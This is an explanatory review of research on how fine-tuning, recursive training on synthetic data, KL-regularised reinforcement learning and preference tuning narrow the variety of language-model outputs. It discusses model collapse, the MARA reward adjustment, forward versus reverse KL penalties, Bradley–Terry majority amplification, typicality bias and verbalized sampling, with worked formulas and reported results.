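A model can have the right spread of probabilities but assign them to the wrong answers. For example, swapping the probabilities of A and C leaves its collision probability at 0.38. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and people's. The median distance fell from 0.32–0.76 before fine-tuning to 0.06–0.11 after fine-tuning on the full data, so the models also became better at predicting which answers people gave.

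The researchers generated 32 computer programs for each of 2,647 problems in CodeNet, a collection of human solutions, and compared their structure, ignoring formatting and variable names. Before fine-tuning, the ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than people, and both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes.

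Limited data can cause errors in both directions. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of A, B and C by counting them in n examples. Each estimate is correct on average, but the expected collision probability is

C(p) + (1 − C(p))/n

With ten examples, this value is 0.44 instead of 0.38, because random unevenness in the sample makes the answers look more concentrated than they are. With 1,000 examples, the difference almost disappears.

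Neural networks also start with probabilities of their own, which small datasets only partly change. Let bᵢ be the average error in option i's probability over many training runs. Skobelev and colleagues show that

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2Σ pᵢbᵢ

where the variance is the total variation in the probabilities between runs. The variance and the squared errors always push towards narrowness. The last term can be negative if the model underestimates common options, for example because it started with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens, and it can then make the model too varied.

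To test this, they trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities. The models that started from random parameters were too varied with the least data but too narrow at most dataset sizes. Those that first learned to favour a few common tokens were much too narrow with little data (a ratio of about 4.5 after 500 sequences). As the paper claims, fine-tuning can err in either direction, but in these experiments the models were more often too narrow.

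### Training on a model's own output

Small sampling errors can accumulate if each new model learns from text that the previous one produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases disappear first, and later the whole distribution can narrow until it hardly resembles the original.

A word that appears on average once in every 2,000 words has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If a model copies the sample's frequencies, it gives a missing word a probability of zero, so the word can never return. Common words last longer, but their frequencies also drift at random until only one word remains. With the three answers A, B and C, the last one left is A in 50% of cases, B in 30% and C in 20%. The variety disappears even though no round favours A over its true share.

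Words can take a long time to disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word that occurred m times in the original data has at least a 1 − exp(−m/k) chance of surviving k rounds of this training. After ten rounds, the chance is at least 63% for a word that occurred ten times and over 99.99% for one that occurred 100 times.

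The same happens with numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose each round draws n numbers from the current distribution and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. This is the same as minimising cross-entropy on the sample. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄:

s² = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)²

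The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the expected value of s² is (1 − 1/n) times the previous variance. After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ times the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds, compared with 90% if n = 1,000. Here the objective favours lower variance, but only because the sample is finite.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays the same in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero in the long run if the sample size is fixed. This happens because random changes multiply. If the variance rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, 75% is left, although the two changes average zero. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs end up with very large variances, while the variance shrinks in nearly all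 the others. With the corrected formula and n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned each generation on text produced by the previous one. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would hardly ever have produced. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

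Part of this narrowing probably came from decoding, because the researchers generated the training text with beam search. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and it doubled the perplexity. But beam search favours likely text even when it avoids repetition, so this check does not separate the effect of beam search from the effect of repeated training.

### Keeping the original data

The fully recursive set-up discards all human text after the first round, but developers do not have to do this. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

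In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each model generate an equally large set of stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on real test stories rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of data alone did not explain the difference, since models trained on a fully synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one still got worse, though more slowly.

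They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace the old in each round, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the i-th round adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, because the new data are a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times the error from the first round.

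Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses and accessories. The test error also rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

Later studies disagree on whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stays below a fixed limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that such a model can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

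Under a stricter definition, called "strong model collapse", a model has collapsed when adding more data no longer improves it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result that 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to cause this, while *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little training data, gives a figure of about 1%. *Position* argues that the main danger is narrow output rather than gibberish, because models would still reproduce common patterns but lose rare ones.

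Larger samples can also slow the loss of variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and studies how the sample size should change from round to round. In the Gaussian example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, even with no real data after the first round. But by the eleventh round, the sample contains over 100,000 numbers.

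The standard precaution is to keep human-written data in the training set, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can also change how they generate synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that targets the skills a model lacks and adds noise during generation, so that the new examples include less likely text.

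## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on text and molecules

Cross-entropy heavily penalises a language model for leaving out answers that people give. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which contains no such penalty, so developers often add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model from which training began. Whether the best policy still produces varied outputs depends on the weight of the penalty, the reference model's probabilities and the differences between rewards. The same mathematics applies to models that write text and models that design molecules.

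### Why one output can maximise reward

If a policy gives output y with probability π(y), and that output earns a reward of R(y), the expected reward is

Σ π(y) R(y)

This is linear in the probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so always giving a highest-scoring output is an optimal policy. It is the only optimal policy if that output scores strictly higher than all the others, as A did in the earlier example with a reward of 1.01.

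Linearity also means that the returns from concentrating probability don't diminish. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds 0.001 to expected reward, whether B started with 50% or 1%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. If the optimiser treats that probability as fixed during each update, the update is the same as for maximising Σ R(y) log π(y). This is the cross-entropy objective with rewards in place of data frequencies, so the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. If A has a reward of 1.01 and B and C have rewards of 1, A gets 33.6% of the probability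 and the others get 33.2% each. However, poor outcomes also get a share, and a thousand further outcomes with rewards of 0.01 would together take 77% of the probability.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀ be the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

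π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the derivation in this form. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) derived a similar solution for a reward with an entropy bonus. As the weight of that bonus approaches zero, the solution concentrates on a single output.

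The table applies the formula to the three answers from earlier, which have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One answer gets a reward of 1.01 and the other two get 1.

| β | A, B and C when A earns 1.01 | A, B and C when C earns 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5%, 28.5%, 19.0% | 49.0%, 29.4%, 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 73.1%, 16.1%, 10.8% | 37.2%, 22.3%, 40.5% |
| 0.001 | A over 99.9% | C over 99.9% |

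A small β produces near-total collapse in both cases. But if C is the better answer, the best policy at β = 0.01 is slightly more varied than the reference model (2.9 effective answers instead of 2.8). A reward can therefore widen the distribution when it favours an answer the reference model rarely gives.

Z is the same for all outputs, so it cancels when comparing two of them:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

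Suppose two outputs have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the output with the higher reward is 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.01, the odds are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. Halving β squares the odds, so they are about 485 million to 1 at β = 0.005.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference model's odds stay the same at any β. The earlier model is right half the time, but if a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, its share of wrong answers falls to about 0.005% at β = 0.1, and the proportions of A, B and C don't change.

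### When collapse is the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use these ratios to argue that the correct solution to the stated problem often has less diversity. In such cases, better optimisation and more computing power would not prevent the loss of diversity. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

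They call a solution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and identify two common set-ups that fail this test. In one, rewards differ and β is small. They describe 0.001 as a common value, at which a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of the higher-reward output. In the other, all correct answers earn the same reward but the reference model strongly prefers some of them. Lowering β then doesn't make the rare correct answers more likely relative to the preferred ones.

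GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small policy that chose among 100 options. One option earned a reward of 0.75 and had a reference probability of about 1.7%, while another earned 1 but had a reference probability of about 0.26%. The two should be equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log probability, which gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the higher-reward option became the more likely of the two under the trained policy when β went from 0.15 to 0.10.

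The argument is strongest when rewards are unequal, because the objective itself can then turn an even distribution into a nearly certain choice. Small errors in a reward model's scores can therefore determine which of two equally good answers the policy keeps. When rewards are equal, "designed to mode collapse" is misleading, because the objective only preserves narrowness already present in the reference model. If the reference model uses one method in 99% of its correct solutions, the best policy does too. Any further narrowing among correct answers must have another cause, such as the optimiser's path.

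An entropy bonus, unlike a KL penalty alone, can even out the reference model's preferences. With a bonus of weight η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(R(y)/(β+η))

If the rewards are equal and η = β, the three answers go from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 42%, 32% and 26%. But the bonus also divides every reward gap by a larger number, so wrong answers keep more probability. If that number is still very small, unequal rewards lead to near-total collapse.

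### Forward and reverse penalties

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is called reverse KL and averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", and some researchers have proposed forward KL to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description assumes a model too simple to match its target. If a single bell curve approximates a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL tends to place it on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. A model that is flexible enough can match both peaks exactly, which brings either divergence to zero.

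The penalty also changes the target. With a forward penalty, the best policy within the reference model's range of outputs is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's odds unchanged. With unequal rewards, the best policy still concentrates as β falls, but much more slowly. In the example where A earns 1.01, B and C together keep about 4.8% at β = 0.001, compared with 0.005% under the reverse penalty. Forward KL therefore softens the collapse without removing its cause.

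### Adjusting the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to cancel the reference model's preferences among good outputs. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good output and picks an anchor z, the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output y then gets the reward

R(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. If A, B and C all earn 1 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1.051 and C gets 1.092. The extra reward exactly offsets their lower reference probabilities, so the best policy gives each answer the same probability. In practice, the method picks an anchor from each batch of sampled outputs, so it cannot raise the probability of an answer that the policy never produces.

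MARA makes good outputs equally likely, so it favours ideas that can be worded in more ways. If one idea has 100 acceptable wordings and another has one, the first gets 100 times the share of the second. The KL penalty is used partly to discourage strange outputs that score well only because the reward is flawed. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA in effect reduces this penalty for high-scoring outputs, and the reduction is largest for those to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability. A faulty reward model could therefore do more damage under MARA.

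### Tests on language and chemical models

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned one point if the format was correct. Under ordinary training, across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, the model gave both answers about equally often in many runs.

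The best policy does not fully explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. Both answers earn the same reward, so the formula keeps the starting model's odds between them, whatever the random seed. Runs that settled on 2 must have drifted there during optimisation. The experiment shows that MARA can counteract this drift, but it is weaker evidence that collapse was optimal under the objective.

In a second test, on open-ended chat, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set. They compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. A second reward model scored quality, and another measure estimated how many of the ten answers were meaningfully distinct.

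| Model | Quality score | Distinct answers out of ten | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the small losses under GRPO and RLOO and the gain under MARA with reverse KL are not clear. MARA with forward KL did better. Embedding diversity fell under all four methods. The starting model had already been post-trained, so its outputs may have had little variety to begin with.

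The third test was on drug discovery. A chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters. Repeated suggestions are of little use because evaluating each candidate is expensive. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for such models. The reward, between 0 and 1, combined simulated binding to a target protein, drug-likeness, a limit on certain chemical groups, and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules.

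On the main task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. At a stricter threshold of 0.85, MARA needed 3,654 evaluations to find its first 100 molecules, while REINVENT needed 4,114. On a harder task that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, MARA found 1,235 molecules above 0.85 and REINVENT found 1,098. These are modest gains from five runs per method, and some depend on the settings. With a larger value of the parameter sigma, REINVENT found more molecules above 0.80 on the harder task than MARA did, 5,544 compared with 5,353.

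More unique molecules did not always mean a wider range of structures. On the main task at the 0.80 threshold, REINVENT generated 67 molecules that were far apart in structure, while MARA generated 59. MARA does not directly optimise for structural differences, so it can favour many similar molecules.

### Does non-zero probability prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, both with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. If the reference model gives every output a non-zero probability, the best policy does so too, because exp(R/β) is always positive for finite rewards. They present this as a way of avoiding mode collapse.

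The mathematical result is correct and does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because the two papers use different standards. In the first example with β = 0.001, C has a probability of about 0.002%. This is above zero, so the policy meets the standard of Juneja and colleagues, but it fails that of GX-Chen and colleagues because a user would have to draw around 55,000 answers to expect to see C once.

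Non-zero probability is also a weak test for language models. They compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero except through rounding. Even a severely collapsed model therefore passes the test, whatever its training objective.

The property still has some practical value because an output with a small probability can become common again if developers change the reward or raise the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 2, odds of 22,000 to 1 fall to about 148 to 1. If the reference model gives an output zero probability, no reward can raise that probability under a reverse KL penalty. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) states this condition for a system that builds molecules step by step, where reinforcement learning can amplify useful steps only if the reference model sometimes takes them.

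### Other divergences in practice

In *The Choice of Divergence*, another ICLR 2026 paper, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the type of penalty. They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL and propose forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of two distributions from their equal mixture.

Their method first samples eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. Training then uses only the divergence on problems the model usually solves, to preserve its existing answers, and only the reward on the rest. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird (the benchmark used for training), Spider (a different set of databases) and mathematics.

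| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results, and every method in the table scored below the starting model at 16 attempts. The large differences appear on Spider and mathematics, but those scores also reflect how much the model forgot about tasks outside its training, so they don't measure only how varied its answers are.

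Li and colleagues say that reverse KL in theory forces the policy towards a single solution. The formula for the best policy contradicts this when rewards are equal, since all correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. During training, however, reverse and forward KL can behave very differently. If a policy drops B and C and always answers A, the reverse KL from the reference model is only log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.007 points of reward, which does little to prevent random drift. The forward KL is infinite. Training also usually estimates reverse KL from the policy's own samples, which no longer include an answer the policy has dropped, whereas samples from the reference model still do.

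The experiment changes more than the divergence, though. For forward KL, Li and colleagues use stored correct answers from the starting model, so this part of training amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. They describe it as a form of rehearsal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the stored answers and the way the problems are divided. A fairer test would give every penalty the same data.

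Their variations show that the division matters. When they applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all 8,958 problems, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, but accuracy with one attempt was 57.4%, lower than under GRPO. When they applied the penalty only to the 692 problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, pass@16 was 73.5% and accuracy with one attempt was 61.4%.

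## Chat models tuned on human preferences

A program can test a database query by running it, or estimate how drug-like a molecule is, but there is no automatic test for a good poem or helpful advice. Developers of chat models therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train on those choices. Many researchers blame this stage, called preference tuning, for making chat models repetitive, and two simple formulas show how it could have that effect. But preference tuning also removes many bad answers, so a tuned model can give a greater number of different good answers than its base model.

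### How choices become a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns choices into scores. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the logistic function σ converts the gap between two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where y is the chosen answer and y′ the rejected one. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's scores,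 usually with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

These scores reflect agreement among raters as well as quality. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the raters hardly care or are split into two camps with strong preferences.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. Any policy π is the best one for the reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the loss for one judgement is

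−log σ(β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)))

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same best policy.

### Measuring similarity in tuned models

In an early comparison of the training stages, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to summarise text, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning made these summaries less varied in wording and in embedding-based measures of meaning. But good summaries of the same text should have much in common, so some of the lost variety may have been error.

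*Artificial Hivemind* tested chat models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. At a temperature of 1, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81, and both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case.

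Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same similarity within models, an average of 0.805 over 15 models and 12 topics. But under their stricter baseline, answers that express different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70–0.72. They also report that the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models on average if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The actual number was eight, which is closer to complete separation of the models' answers than to complete mixing.

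Schaeffer and colleagues tried to add the missing comparison with people, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they collected from crowdworkers. People may also favour the metaphor of time as a river, which goes back to Heraclitus. Because *Artificial Hivemind* did not compare models before and after each training stage, it cannot show that preference tuning caused the similarity.

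### A small majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how preference tuning can exaggerate a majority. Suppose a prompt has two answers, and a share p of raters prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

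If 60% of raters prefer A, the reference model is evenly split and β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
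|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is a little misleading, since without any penalty the best policy would always answer A. Their more specific point is that a single number, β, controls two different things. The KL divergence can be written as

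KL(π‖π₀) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

The first term rewards varied outputs, and the second rewards outputs that the reference model often gives. A higher β strengthens both, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two terms separately. It has the same best policy as the entropy bonus that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed. Adding an extra entropy weight of η raises the raters' odds to the power 1/(β + η) instead of 1/β. In the 60% example with β = 0.1, an η of 0.1 lowers the share of A from 98% to 88%, and an η of 0.9 lowers it to 60%, matching the raters.

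They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with both methods. In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO version often gave the doctor the same name. The version trained with η = β produced more varied stories. Raising the temperature of the DPO model to 1.4 also added variety, but many of the stories then contained strings that were not words.

Exaggerating a majority preference is sometimes appropriate. Raters disagreed on about 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If answer A is better and 40% of raters misjudged it, a developer would want the model to give A nearly every time. But if the question is how to reduce inequality and the raters disagree about values, giving A nearly every time hides a view that 40% of them hold. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these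 cases from the choices alone.

Slocum and colleagues also say that the best policy would nearly always use one of two synonyms, even if people have no strong preference between them. This is true if 51% of people prefer one synonym and β = 0.01, but not if people are evenly split, because a tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

Errors in the reward model can have the same effect as a small majority. *Artificial Hivemind* collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores agreed less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality, so the models may give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. A small β would magnify these false differences. However, any measure will correlate less with human ratings that hardly differ, so the weaker agreement does not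 by itself show that the reward models are poor.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also create reward gaps by preferring familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and point to psychological research in which people liked things more when they were familiar or easy to process. They use the base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

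r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real value to the user, and α is the strength of the bias. If the base model is also the reference for the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal real value, tuning therefore raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. With α = β, the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.3. If α is ten times β, the most common answer's probability rises to over 99%.

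Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

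Zhang and colleagues fitted these estimates to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimates are not values for the formula's α. For a 200-token answer, the log-probability of the whole answer is 200 times the per-token average.

The result shows that people rated more typical text higher, but this does not necessarily mean they were biased. Clear and well-organised answers may be both more probable and more helpful than confusing ones that are equally correct. In that case, part of the estimated α reflects real differences in quality.

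Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a more fundamental cause than flaws in the algorithm, because even a perfect reward model would learn it from the ratings. But the formula depends on α/β, so the same bias has little effect when β is large. The majority effect and the typicality effect are therefore compatible. Raters' preference for familiar text can create small reward gaps, which a small β turns into large differences in probability.

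### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the sampling settings did little to restore variety in the *Artificial Hivemind* experiments. With a temperature of 2 and min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure here is weak evidence about other methods.

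Changing the prompt works better. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. They compared this with asking for one joke at a time and asking for five jokes without probabilities, keeping the total number of answers the same. The table gives embedding diversity averaged over several chat models (100% is the maximum), with human ratings of how different pairs of answers were, from 1 to 4, in brackets.

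| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4% (1.90) | 22.2% (2.74) | 30.0% (1.83) |
| Five answers | 18.3% (2.07) | 29.6% (2.76) | 58.8% (2.93) |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9% (2.39) | 34.7% (3.06) | 62.5% (3.01) |

Verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for five jokes without probabilities achieved almost all of this gain. Asking for five stories this way achieved over half of the gain but barely changed the human ratings. Also asking for probabilities therefore seems to help most with longer creative texts.

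Zhang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so both stages reduced diversity. With verbalized sampling, the DPO version kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% when asked for single poems.

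Tuned models can evidently still produce many answers that they rarely give by default, but this does not show that tuning preserves the base model's probabilities. A model that writes five jokes in one response can avoid repeating the earlier ones, whereas it has no access to the other jokes when each is sampled separately. Asking for five jokes is also a different prompt from asking for one, so it does not increase the variety of answers to the original prompt.

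The best evidence that chat models retain the probabilities they learned in pretraining comes from asking them about US states. When Claude 4 Sonnet stated a probability for each state, the averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a large collection of training text (KL divergence of 0.12). When asked simply to name a state, models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. However, a model could also estimate the probabilities from what it knows about the states' size and fame.

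Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as addressing the model as a poet known for unexpected imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been chance. The share of answers with no clear central idea roughly doubled, so some of the added variety may have been vagueness.

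### Default answers and the ability to change them

A narrow default matters less if users can get something else by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also weakens a model's steerability, its ability to adopt a viewpoint when told to. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.

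For each of six pairs of values, one study trained one copy of a model towards each side. It used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. This is what the objective trains models to do, since every example answer took the same side.

As training continued, the models also became less likely to choose the opposing action when explicitly told to. This happened under all three methods and extended to questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. A weaker KL penalty made the decline worse. The decline came later in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing action after they had stopped choosing it.

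Llama-3.1's steerability eventually fell to near zero. A question counts towards steerability only if the model follows instructions in both directions, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero even though it follows half of the instructions.

When Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked which action matched it, the models usually failed on the same questions, so most of the failures did not look like refusals. The researchers then trained the affected Llama-3.1 models only on these matching questions. After a few updates, steerability on new questions rose to over 90%, while the default answers mostly stayed the same.

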